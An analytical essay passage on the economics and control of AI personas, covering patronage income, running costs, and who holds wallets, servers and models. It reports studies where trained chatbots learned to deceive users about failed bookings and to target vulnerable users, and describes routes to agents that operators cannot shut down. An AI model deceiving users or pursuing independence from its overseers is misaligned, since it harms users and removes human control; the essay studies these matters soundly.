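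The experiment leaves out most of what would matter to a persona living on patronage. It had one round of training and involved no money or running costs, and the models had no lasting character that anyone could grow fond of. The audience saw only the finished messages. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned, and a simulated shopper could not return the case if it turned out to be made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm.

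### A susceptible few

El and Zou trained on the majority's choice, but a persona's money may come from a small minority of its followers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown that such a minority could affect what a model learns. They trained Llama-3-8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage these users. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from information about their character. It encouraged those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

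In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the changes from training.

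The users in this study were language models, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what training can do with such users, but doesn't measure how common they are.

Money could have the same effect as ratings. Suppose a persona has 100 followers. Two of them would each give $500 if it convinced them that it was suffering, and the other 98 would each give $5 whatever it did. The two would provide $1,000 and the rest $490. Patronage would then reward the persona for finding those two people, and almost anyone else who talked to it would see nothing wrong. A persona could do this in private chats, but not easily through public posts, because all its followers see the same ones.

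### When honesty and usefulness pay

A persona that exaggerates can attract more customers but lose them sooner, so it may earn more from one-time sales and less from subscriptions. Suppose an honest persona attracts 100 subscribers and loses 10% of them each month, while one that exaggerates attracts 120 and loses 15%. Subscribers stay with the honest persona for an average of ten months and with the other for less than seven, so the honest persona collects about 1,000 monthly payments and the other about 800. If each person instead bought a token once, the exaggerating persona would make 120 sales and the honest one 100.

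This works only if customers can discover the truth and can leave without losing much. Companion users often lose a lot by leaving. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who could have recreated a character on another service but felt that it would not be the same companion. Another considered spending money they "did not really have" to see how a new companion would develop. The company controls the memory and the model that make a companion feel familiar, so leaving the company means giving up the relationship, and a subscriber may put up with a good deal of dishonesty to keep it.

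Usefulness may bring in repeat payments more reliably than charm does. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions became less engaging over time, but people's judgements of their helpfulness relative to the cold versions stayed stable. A subscriber who pays for help with her tax return has the same reason to renew next year, and she can find out fairly quickly if the advice was wrong.

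The most deceptive agent does not necessarily win, even where deception helps. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents bid against one another for contracts. One group of strong models won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception, but only 66% when the instructions permitted it, though their bids were then much more deceptive. Competition of this kind might favour moderate exaggeration, much as people in Kirk's trial preferred moderate warmth. Agents in such simulations can also become more deceptive over time, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that in one bidding experiment they did so by rewriting their own instructions, without any selection between agents.

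A marketplace can also make honesty profitable when customers cannot check the truth themselves. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that language-model agents often become less honest once lying is profitable, and it proposes reputation penalties set by the marketplace's operator. An anonymous seller can escape a bad reputation by changing its name, but this would be harder for a famous entertainment persona, which would lose its paying audience.

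## Whether income from attention covers a persona's costs

An audience's affection keeps a persona running only if it brings in enough money to cover the persona's costs. Copying the persona takes more money, because each copy has its own costs. The amount needed depends mainly on which model the persona uses, how often it runs and how many people work on it.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating costs:

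E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the agent's revenue, and E[R] is the average of the possible revenues, weighted by how likely each is. The costs are:

- Inference: running the underlying model, whether the agent pays a provider by the token or rents processors by the hour.
- Tools: outside services the agent uses. In Stackwell's *What AI Agents Actually Cost to Run (Real Numbers)*, an AI agent lists $5 a month for email and $5 for every 1,000 calls to X's programming interface, through which software reads and writes posts.
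- Cloud: renting a server and storage. Stackwell's website ran on a free tier, apart from about $10 a year for its domain name.
- Transactions: fees for moving cryptocurrency.
- Retries: model calls and tool use that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

An agent can also spend money while it has nothing to do. In *$600 to Live* (2026), an OpenClaw agent posting as sami openlife describes its first three days. Its creator had given it $600 for thirty days, after which it would have to earn its own living. The software woke it every five minutes, day and night. Each time, it read its notes, found nothing to do and wrote that it was going back to sleep. More than forty of these wake-ups used $0.85 of a $1 daily budget, or about two cents each. At that rate, a full day of wake-ups would cost about $6. The creator fixed the problem by changing one setting.

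The formula leaves out wages because Qu and colleagues are interested in agents that need no human help. Nearly every persona with an income does have human help, so there are two thresholds. A persona might earn enough to pay for its computing but not enough to also pay the people who maintain it, draw its pictures and answer complaints.

### A week on $200

The cheap model that Qu and colleagues mention costs about $1 an hour, or about $168 a week if it runs continuously. They also cite a developer, Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week from the platforms that carried them, or roughly ten cents a post.

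If Benavides's agent had run on the $1-an-hour model, it would have had $32 left at the end of the week. Announcing each post on X would have taken at least 2,000 calls, which would have cost $10 at Stackwell's price and left $22. One hour of the developer's time would probably have used up the rest. If the platforms had rejected one post in six, revenue would have fallen to about $167, less than the model alone would have cost.

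If a copy needs four weeks of running costs, or $672, to get started, even an agent that saved the full $32 a week would take 21 weeks to pay for one. It isn't clear that a second agent publishing another 2,000 posts a week would attract enough readers to earn another $200. The $200 figure comes from a developer's LinkedIn post about a single good week, so such an agent may usually earn much less.

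### How long a grant lasts

Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal a $50,000 grant, which would cover nearly six years of spending at $168 a week. How long such a grant would last depends on the model and on whether the persona needs a voice or video.

An agent that runs only when it has work to do can be very cheap. SaaStr, which runs events and a website about the software business, paid $254 in one month for two such agents, or about $29 a week each.

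The AI Village is much more expensive. It is a public experiment in which agents built on leading models work together on goals such as raising money for charity. AI Digest, which runs it, estimates in its June 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, that running the village around the clock would cost about $500,000 a year more, or about $14 an hour for each of the original four agents. These agents operate a computer through screenshots, which use many more tokens than text does. Model prices have also changed since then, so the figure is a rough guide to what a heavy user of a top model might pay.

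Prices for synthetic speech vary widely, and the table assumes $3 per hour of speech. For video, it uses $25 a minute, based on *On pricing* in Nico's Neural Notes, a newsletter by the maker of an AI music video service. At that rate, a perfectionist using the service's best models might spend $100 on a four-minute video.

| Set-up | Cost per week | $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that runs only when needed | $29 | 33 years |
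| Cheap model, running nonstop | $168 | 5.7 years |
| The same, with four hours of speech a day | $252 | 3.8 years |
| Cheap model, with one four-minute video a day | $868 | 13 months |
| Top model operating a computer nonstop | $2,400 | 21 weeks |
| Cheap model, with nonstop video | $252,000 | 33 hours |

Nobody would run a persona on the terms in the last row. Personas that appear live on screen instead use an animated figure that an ordinary graphics card can move in real time.

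Qu and colleagues report that the price of running a given model is falling quickly, but that agent software such as OpenClaw pushes costs up by using a great many tokens. They also point out that tests of agents rarely measure revenue and cost together, so an agent can do well on a test while losing money on every task.

### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama, the AI character that the developer Vedal streams on Twitch, earns far more than its computing is likely to cost. Its best-documented income comes from "hype trains", runs of gifts that last as long as viewers keep adding to them. During one on 1 January 2025, viewers bought 84,904 subscriptions and gave 1.2 million Bits, Twitch's currency for tips. Tubefilter (2025) estimated that the channel's share was nearly $212,000 from subscriptions and $12,000 from Bits. The subscription estimate assumes that every subscription was the cheapest kind, at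 $4.99 a month, and that Twitch kept half.

The event lasted about three hours. At $1 an hour, the proceeds would pay for running a cheap model for more than 25 years. Part of the money was advertising, because the makers of the video game Valorant matched some of the viewers' gifts and supplied more than 18,000 of the subscriptions.

The channel did even better a year later, with more than 160,000 active subscriptions in early January 2026, the most on Twitch, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026). The human streamer in second place, Jynxzi, had about 74,000. By the method used for the previous year's event, 160,000 subscriptions are worth about $400,000 to the channel. The true figure could be lower if some subscribers paid less. The Information reported some years ago that Twitch was planning cheaper subscriptions outside the United States.

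Most of this income was temporary. Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel* reports that about 158,000 of the subscriptions were gifts. A gift pays for one month of someone else's subscription, with no commitment to renew it. Horetski's *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* (2026) reports that Jynxzi was back in first place by 26 January.

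Spilled, a small gaming site, reports that the channel had about 7,500 subscriptions before rising to 150,000 in five days. Such a fast rise is hard to reconcile with the 119,000 that Tubefilter reports for December. If 7,500 is about right for a quiet month, subscriptions bring in roughly $19,000 in such a month. That would be a good living for one person or a modest one for a small team.

Tips add to this income. Ye and colleagues counted 838 paid messages in 20.6 hours of ordinary streams. Payers spent an average of $16.04 each if they were not subscribers and $13.89 if they were. Some sent more than one message, so the total must be below 838 times $16.04, or about $13,400, which limits these payments to about $650 an hour before deductions. A tenth of that would cover the hourly cost of an expensive model.

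Ye and colleagues also argue that Neuro-sama's income is unusually stable. Its tips were spread more evenly across streams, with a Gini coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the two human streamers. But the researchers deliberately left out special events, and in their survey, 68% of the fans who had paid said they mainly did so on special occasions. Tips may therefore be steady across ordinary streams while the year's income still depends on a few weeks around Christmas.

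Neuro-sama's computing needs seem modest. On a 2024 version of the channel's Twitch page, Vedal lists a single home computer with one high-end graphics card and asks donors to help him pay for processing power. A machine like that might use 0.6 kilowatts at full load. At 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it all week would cost about $30 in electricity. Vedal has not explained how the language model behind Neuro-sama works, and the present system may need more hardware.

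Human work is the larger cost. Neuro-sama had become Vedal's full-time job by mid-2023. The Twitch page also credits people who drew the avatar, prepared it for animation, designed the screens and created the alert sound. Humans write and produce the original songs. When the channel broke its record in January 2026, Vedal was away, and a human streamer, Camila, encouraged further gifts by promising, among other things, to pay for a new avatar.

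Some of Vedal's work goes into keeping the show fresh. A fan quoted by Tubefilter says that Vedal had to remove a metal pipe sound effect because Neuro-sama kept playing it, and that a memory upgrade let Neuro-sama call him a mosquito for weeks. Each change gives the audience something new to laugh at. Without a developer, the character might become stale fairly quickly.

The eight streams that Ye and colleagues studied averaged about two and a half hours, although Jynxzi thought he had lost to an AI that streams all day and night. Vedal began with nine-hour sessions and shortened them, partly for maintenance and partly so that viewers would not get bored. A persona gains little from being able to stream nonstop if its viewers tire of watching.

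### Virtual influencers

Virtual influencers are computer-made characters that appear in pictures and videos on social media, usually to advertise products. According to Net Influencer's *AI-Generated Streamer Neuro-sama Becomes Twitch’s Most-Subscribed Channel* (2026), content from virtual creators has become mainstream. This popularity doesn't show that the characters are profitable, and the companies that own them seldom publish their financial accounts.

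Many virtual entertainers are not AI personas. Ironmouse, whom The Information profiled as the first female streamer with more than 100,000 paying Twitch subscribers, is an animated character played by a human performer who talks, swears and thanks people for tips for hours on air. Her success shows that audiences will pay a cartoon figure generously, but a person supplies the figure's wit and stamina. Replacing the performer with a language model would save her wages but not the artists' or managers'.

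A hypothetical studio posts a one-minute video of its character every day, at $25 a minute, and employs two people at $50,000 a year each. The videos cost $175 a week and the wages about $1,900, so the studio needs nearly $2,100 a week from sponsors to cover its costs. More than nine tenths of that goes to the staff, so the studio would need almost as much sponsorship even if video were free.

### Income from token trading

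Blockworks observed in 2024 that AI attracts too much attention and too little money, and that memecoins turn attention into money. Truth Terminal did this by holding tokens that rose in price. A newer arrangement pays a persona a small fee every time somebody trades its token, so the persona earns money even when the price is falling, as long as people keep trading.

Launching a token and collecting the fees takes little effort. Clawnch, a service described in the documentation for the blockchain network Base, lets agents on Moltbook do both. Clawnch's own token dates from 31 January 2026, when Moltbook was at its most famous.

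If a persona receives half a percent of every trade in its token, it needs $33,600 of trading a week to cover the $168 weekly cost of a cheap model. A popular token might reach that volume in minutes, but sustaining it every week for a year would be hard for most tokens.

Scallywag Labs says its bot for a token named YARR checks the fees every hour and collects them once they reach $10, presumably so that transaction costs don't use up small amounts. A fifth goes to the company for development, and most of the rest goes into a treasury of YARR and other cryptocurrencies, including tokens connected with AI agents. If the persona in the example gave up the same share, it would need $42,000 of trades a week. The treasury is also risky, since a slump in AI tokens would reduce both the fees and the value of the savings.

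Felix, an OpenClaw agent belonging to the writer Nat Eliason, has both a token and a business. In Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), Eliason says he was posting about the agent on X when crypto enthusiasts began urging him to accept fees from tokens they had made. He ignored them for about a week. Then somebody launched a token for Felix and assigned him the fees. Eliason told Felix to build a company and make a million dollars.

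Eliason says the trading fees can cover model calls by Felix and its "employees". In March 2026 the main bill was only $200 a month, for a subscription to Anthropic's Claude. He said he was taking a risk by admitting this in public. If Felix paid per token instead of a flat fee, the bill could be much higher.

It is unclear how much the token earned. The Next New Thing, a newsletter, later listed $177,417 of lifetime revenue for Felix by product. All of it came from sales of products such as a guide to using OpenClaw and ready-made instructions for other agents, with no token fees listed. Eliason dismisses the idea that a project whose only income comes from promoting a coin is a real business.

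The sales depended on attention too. After Eliason discussed Felix on a podcast, so many people bought its products that the agent could not keep up with its email. It confused support questions with sales enquiries and missed some messages. Eliason and Felix then set up two more agents, one for support and one for sales. Eliason still handles the problems that neither Felix nor the support agent can solve, and he supplies ideas, feedback and publicity. His unpaid time is probably the company's largest cost.

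### The AI Village's charity appeals

The agents of the AI Village have twice raised money from the public for charity. They could not have spent it on themselves, but the totals give some idea of what agents can raise by appealing to people.

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first attempt, in spring 2025. Four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for one charity and 9 for the other. The average gift was therefore about $76, and the total was 28% of the agents' $7,000 goal.

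Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It created the first donation page, posted regularly on Twitter and sent a press release. The other agents often wrote documents that nobody needed. One spent its time building a reputation on Reddit until the site suspended it for being a bot.

Models and servers for the village cost about $3,700 a month at the time, not counting developers. The donations would have covered a little over half of that, but very little of the cost of the staff. AI Digest had the equivalent of 2.75 full-time employees, who also worked on other projects, and asked for $800,000 to continue for a year.

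People who wanted the experiment itself to continue gave much larger amounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who had suggested the village, gave $100,000, about fifty times what the agents raised in their first campaign. Another donor, Joel Becker, directed $71,700 to the project because he considered it a promising way to study AI. These donors were patrons in a sense, but they were paying for research and public education, so a more charming agent might not have received any more from them.

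The second appeal, in spring 2026, was for Doctors Without Borders. It raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, which contains a summary written by a Claude model. The AI Village (2026) donation page had a goal of $5,000. For weeks the agents believed they had beaten the previous year's total, which they thought was $232, until a staff member told them it was $1,984.

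They responded by building a 29-page campaign site, making two videos and two games, and writing a poem that would become public when donations reached $500. Total donations rose from $300 to $510 in about ten days. One enthusiastic human follower tested nearly everything and pointed out what didn't work.

The agents of 2026 ran on much better models but raised about a quarter as much as those in the first appeal. Novelty may explain some of the difference, since the first appeal was an unusual event and the second was an anniversary. The charities were also different, and by 2026 the agents needed approval before contacting strangers. Two appeals are too few to separate these causes, but they show that a more capable agent with more to offer can still fail to find people willing to pay.

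### Paying for the computer and paying the people

The cases look quite different once wages count as a cost. The last two columns compare the money raised with the cost of computing alone, and then with the cost of computing and staff.

| Case | Income and period | Enough for computing? | Enough for staff too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogging agent | $200 in a week | Barely, on a cheap model | No |
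| Neuro-sama, quiet month | About $19,000, plus tips | Almost certainly | Probably, for a small team |
| Neuro-sama, January 2026 | About $400,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Felix | $177,417 in sales within months, token fees unknown | Yes | Probably, if Eliason took a salary |
| AI Village, 2025 | $1,984 in 30 days, all for charity | About half | No |

An operator's unpaid work is also patronage. If the operator's time is worth $25 an hour and the persona needs ten hours a week, the operator is donating $250 of work a week, more than the cheap model costs. A persona with a small income may therefore survive because one person likes it, even though the public seems to be supporting it, judging by its accounts.

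The need for staff also limits how many personas can be copied. A second Neuro-sama would need another computer and somebody to do Vedal's job. Vedal looks after both Neuro-sama and Evil Neuro, but one developer can't look after a hundred characters. If software takes over this work, staff costs will shrink and the simple break-even formula will apply to more personas.

### Why averages mislead

The average income of a group of personas can be far above what most of them earn. Suppose a hundred personas each cost $728 a month to run on the cheap model, and in one month one of them earns $400,000 while the other 99 earn $50 each. The average income is about $4,050, more than five times the cost, yet 99 personas cannot cover their costs. Real figures are probably skewed in the same direction, because Neuro-sama has far more followers than any other AI streamer, and journalists write about personas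 that break records rather than those with few viewers.

Averages over time can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a persona has a one-in-ten chance each week of a hit that brings in $2,000, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is $200 a week, which is $32 more than it needs to break even. But if it starts with only four weeks of savings, there is a 66% chance (0.9^4) that the money will run out before the first hit. With twenty weeks of savings, that chance falls to 12%. Early gifts or luck can therefore decide which of two equally popular personas survives.

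Income from attention also tends to shrink. Gift subscriptions expire after a month, and audiences get used to a joke. A token can lose most of its value in weeks, as GOAT did, and a persona that depends on trading fees earns nothing once people stop trading. A fall in the whole memecoin market, like the one that followed Spore.fun's launch, can reduce many personas' income at once.

Popularity can increase costs faster than income. Neuro-sama's chat received about 550,000 messages during the 20.6 hours that Ye and colleagues recorded, or more than seven a second. Only about one message in 650 came with a payment. Neuro-sama can afford so many unpaid messages because it answers only a few of them, aloud, and broadcasts each reply to the whole audience.

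A companion that talks to people privately has to answer each of them. Suppose a subscriber pays $5 a month and sends 100 messages a day. For each reply, the model reads 4,000 tokens of earlier conversation and instructions and writes 200. Over 30 days, it reads 12 million tokens and writes 600,000. At an assumed price of $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, this costs $4.32, which leaves 68 cents for everything else. With a model ten times as expensive, the operator would lose about $38 a month on this subscriber.

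The most devoted users are then the least profitable, unless they pay more or the operator limits how much they can talk. Large companies have the same problem. According to Nico's Neural Notes, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI was losing money on a $200-a-month subscription because people used it so heavily. A company with investors can absorb such losses for years. A persona relying on its own income would have to use a cheaper model, which might make it duller, or write shorter replies to the people who like it most.

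## Who controls the money and the computers

In its record month, Neuro-sama brought in enough money to run several hundred copies of a persona on a cheap model. The money belonged to Vedal, who could spend it however he liked. A persona's income buys computing power only if whoever controls the income chooses to spend it that way.

The custody gap is the difference between how much money people raise in a persona's name and how much control the persona itself has over that money and the computers it runs on. The seed-money view is right only if this gap closes, while under the performer view it should stay wide.

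### Six parts of control

Control of a persona has six parts, and different people or companies often hold them:

- Legal ownership: whose property a court would say the money is. The cryptocurrency site CryptoRank notes that AI agents are not yet legal entities, so a persona cannot own anything in its own right.
- Wallet keys: the secret numbers that authorise cryptocurrency payments. Several people can share this power, for example by requiring two signatures out of three.
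- The right to spend: permission to buy things without asking each time, usually up to a limit. The agent sami openlife had a budget of a dollar a day.
- Accounts that buy computing power: logins at hosting companies and model providers, usually in a human's name.
- The server: the machine that runs the agent software. Its owner can unplug it.
- Access to the underlying model: a company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

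A persona can have one kind of control without the others. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a prize pool while people tried to talk it into paying out. Humans could not overrule its decisions and could get the money only by persuading it. Freysa therefore had a real right to spend, but only from the prize pool.

An agent can also have a secure identity and no power over its computer. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built such an agent around a tiny neural network with 416 weights, all calculated from the agent's private key. At each step, the agent had to prove that it was still using those weights to a test version of the Solana blockchain, which rejected a substitute network. The agent ran for 2.36 days, and somebody had to restart it twice from the host computer. Suzuki acknowledges that the operator could still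 have halted or seized it.

### Truth Terminal's fortune

Truth Terminal could not spend any of the money in its wallet without human help. Walker gives two figures for the wallet's peak value in 2025, about $50 million and more than $66 million.

According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey said in autumn 2024 that he was managing the wallet himself. He planned to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the persona's needs. He said he would leave the wallet's tokens alone until there was a transparent process for making decisions.

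ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the new foundation was to manage the persona's wallet and intellectual property, and that Ayrey discussed with a financial committee how to handle the tokens without upsetting the market. CryptoRank valued the portfolio at $43 million but noted that selling the tokens would more or less end the projects behind them. Ayrey and the committee accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer and sold part of the persona's Fartcoin on 21 January 2025.

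They spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT, which they planned to hold for the long term. Ayrey owned GOAT himself, so he may have had a personal interest in its price. He had said the previous autumn, however, that he had stopped trading it because he knew too much about how the persona worked. A committee is useful here because the persona cannot stop a trade that benefits its operator more than itself. It is unclear whether this committee could have overruled Ayrey.

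ChainCatcher reports that the foundation could afford to hire staff, give grants and buy graphics processors. Truth Terminal had asked Andreessen for its own processor the previous July. The foundation could now buy it one if the humans in charge agreed.

In October 2025, Walker described Ayrey's longer-term plan, the Truth Collective, as a future non-profit that would own the persona's wallets, intellectual property and other digital assets until the law allows AIs to own property. Ayrey says he wants the persona to "own itself". Until then, legal ownership would pass from Ayrey to the non-profit, so the money would no longer depend on him alone, but people would still hold the keys and sign the transactions.

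The persona also cannot post on X without Ayrey, although a program he calls World Interface lets it operate a computer, open applications and browse the web. He told Walker that complete autonomy would be easy to arrange but irresponsible.

Human control can fail too. On 29 October 2024, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account by impersonating him to the company that managed his website's domain name, then used the account to promote their own memecoin. He got it back after three days. The wallets and the persona's own account were safe, and his team later moved the persona's assets to a more secure wallet.

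### TEE_HEE

Truth Terminal's followers had to take Ayrey's word that he wasn't writing the posts. In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and the crypto groups Teleport and Flashbots tried to remove the need for such trust with TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. They ran it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor.

The sealed program generated the wallet's key itself and never released it, so nobody else could sign a payment. Taking control of the X account was harder because humans had opened it. The program replaced the password with one that no human had seen and disconnected everyone else. It then posted every half hour.

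The processor also produced a signed certificate that identified the code it was running and named the X account. Anyone could compare the certificate with the published code. If they matched and the hardware was secure, the developers could not be posting as TEE_HEE or spending its money.

This is a stronger guarantee than Truth Terminal's followers had, but it covers only what happened inside the sealed hardware. The underlying model ran elsewhere, and TEE_HEE reached it through OpenRouter. TEE_HEE's makers said they were trusting OpenRouter to pass on the model's real answers. They had also written the software that decided when the agent acted.

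The guarantee was also limited to the first seven days after launch. The program was then to reveal the account's login details to a human administrator, who could recover the account or give it to another AI. After that, the original certificate could not show whether a new post came from the program or a person.

The makers could also have stopped TEE_HEE at any time by unplugging the single machine it ran on. OpenRouter could have refused its requests, and X could have suspended its account. In each case the money would have stayed in the wallet, but it would not have brought the agent back.

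The table compares TEE_HEE in its first week with Truth Terminal in 2025.

| Part of control | Truth Terminal | TEE_HEE |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Humans, with a non-profit planned | Unclear, but not the program |
| Wallet keys | Ayrey and his colleagues | The sealed program |
| Right to spend | Ayrey, advised by a committee | The sealed program |
| Accounts that buy computing power | Ayrey and his colleagues | Probably its makers |
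| Server | Ayrey or his suppliers | Its makers |
| Underlying model | A version of Llama that Ayrey trained | OpenRouter and its suppliers |

TEE_HEE's makers thought audiences would want proof that an AI is independent of its operator. They compare an AI whose operator can intervene with a tightrope walker wearing a safety rope, whose act is less exciting to watch. If patrons agreed, they would give more to personas that could prove their independence, which would help close the custody gap.

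There is little sign so far that patrons care who controls an AI persona's money and computers. Truth Terminal's wallet reached tens of millions of dollars while its creator, Andy Ayrey, approved every post. Some traders sold the GOAT token over a spelling mistake because they cared who was writing the posts, but that doesn't show that they cared who could shut down the server.

### Four levels of independence

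Qu and colleagues divide the path from ordinary software to a self-sovereign agent into four levels:

1. A tool-assisted agent can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. The sponsor can end it by stopping the program or cancelling its access.
2. An economically self-sustained agent controls its own funds, buys its own services and can expect to earn at least as much as it spends.
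3. A replication-persistent agent can also start new copies of itself without help, so the loss of one machine does not end the line.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its own methods and code, test the changes and undo those that fail. This lets it keep going when prices or rules change.

A Level 2 agent still runs on a particular machine or through an account tied to somebody's identity. Its host can switch it off however much money it has, because the money is useless unless a running program can spend it. Even a very large gift therefore cannot guarantee that a persona that depends on patronage will keep running for long.

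The levels depend on both income and control of that income, and existing personas tend to have one without the other. Neuro-sama and Truth Terminal have brought in far more than their computing costs, but humans control the funds, so both are still at Level 1. TEE_HEE controlled a wallet, but its makers had not set it up to support itself financially. Patrons can supply the money that Level 2 requires, but a persona can reach that level only if its operator gives up control of the money.

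Agents that act outside their operators' intentions do not necessarily gain more control over money or computing power. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* discusses agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay calls them rogue but "not truly sovereign" because they did not copy their weights or try to get replacement computing power. It predicts that agents that pay for their own computing will exist sooner or later.

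### Attempts to close the gap

Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, lists this claim among the field's misconceptions.

Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on experience instead of following fixed rules, which modern agents already have to a large degree. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet automates payments so no human has to approve each one, but it provides neither kind of autonomy, and conventional financial systems can automate payments too.

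The survey also helps explain why TEE_HEE's sealed hardware was not enough. Computer security has three traditional goals:

- Confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the secrets.
- Integrity: outsiders cannot tamper with the program.
- Availability: the program keeps running when people need it.

A trusted execution environment provides confidentiality and integrity, but somebody can still turn the machine off. A blockchain provides integrity and availability because thousands of computers run the same program and no single owner can stop them all. But it usually doesn't keep data secret, and running a large language model on thousands of computers would be prohibitively expensive. A persona's wallet can therefore be much harder to shut down than the model that writes its posts.

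*Sovereign Agents* considers what happens when developers combine these technologies. Hu and Rong call an agent sovereign if no single party can override or end it, and they treat this as a matter of degree. They call the underlying systems' resistance to intervention "infrastructural hardness". The same agent would be easy to stop on an ordinary cloud server but much harder in sealed hardware on a network of independently owned machines.

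They place Spore.fun near the end of the scale for agents that are hardest to shut down, because its developers could neither read the agents' keys nor stop the agents once they were running. Being hard to shut down did not help the first agent's thirteen descendants attract enough money to survive, and all of them were dead by May 2025.

Truth Terminal has been considered only partly sovereign because X could suspend its account. Even this overstates its independence, since Ayrey could stop it more easily than X could.

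In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) worry about hard systems because sometimes nobody can find a responsible person, and sometimes the responsible person is known but cannot change what is running. Their example is Tornado Cash, a blockchain service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. It continued to run after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

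Tornado Cash is a poor model for a persona. It is a fixed program that stays on the blockchain without anybody running a language model for it, whereas a persona needs computing power each time it generates text. *Sovereign Agents* recognises this dependence and suggests that it gives society some leverage. Even an agent that nobody can directly override needs people to buy its tokens and suppliers to sell it computing power.

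Closing the gap could also leave patrons worse off. If a persona wastes or misuses a gift now, its admirers can complain to the operator. With a sovereign agent, the network operator and the hardware manufacturer could both say that they cannot see inside the sealed hardware. Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal identity, like a company's, so that people could sue them, but worry that developers would use this to escape blame. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize an agent's money while keeping the people who enabled the agent or profited from it liable.

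### What GPT-4o's admirers could not buy

Users attached to GPT-4o had limited control over whether OpenAI kept it available. After they protested against its removal in August 2025, OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI permanently retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite another campaign to save it.

The first protest shows that users had influence, since the company gave them what they wanted for six months. But they held none of the six parts of control. Their subscriptions paid for ChatGPT as a whole, and OpenAI decided which models to include.

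More money would not have let admirers keep GPT-4o running, because OpenAI had never released the weights. If 10,000 admirers had each redirected a $20 monthly subscription to a fund for this purpose, the fund would have received $200,000 a month. That would have been enough to rent many processors, but the admirers would have had no copy of the model to run on them.

Truth Terminal is in a better position because Ayrey built it from Llama. Meta could stop offering Llama without affecting the copies people already have. If Ayrey published Truth Terminal's fine-tuned weights, its fans could keep a version running without his permission or Meta's.

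This difference also affects selection. When a company retires a model, every persona that depends on it has to move to another model or stop, however popular it is. A persona is more likely to continue if its character survives a change of model, or if its operator chose a downloadable model. Admirers did not pay for either quality and may not notice it until the model is gone.

### When the operator keeps the proceeds

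Most personas with an income work under the arrangement that *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes for blockchain agents in general. The owner holds the keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the surplus. Public taste determines how much money a persona brings in, but the owner decides how many copies of it to run with that money.

Suppose two personas each cost $728 a month to run. The funnier one earns $6,000 a month, and its operator spends the surplus on rent and holidays. The duller one earns $3,000, and its operator uses the surplus to run three more copies. The duller persona is then four times as common as the funnier one, even though the public gave it half as much money.

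If many operators behaved like this, the population of personas would come to reflect the operators' ambitions as well as the audience's taste. Operators have reasons to favour traits that fans never see, such as low running costs, little need for supervision and a low risk of scandal. A persona that argued convincingly for its own bank account might delight its fans but annoy the operator, who decides whether to copy it. This would still be real selection, but it would favour personas that make money for their operators over those that act independently.

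Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money between a developer and an agent's copies. Each copy can have its own wallet and keep everything it earns. All the copies can share one wallet, which the developer can empty. Or each copy can have its own wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus as a tax.

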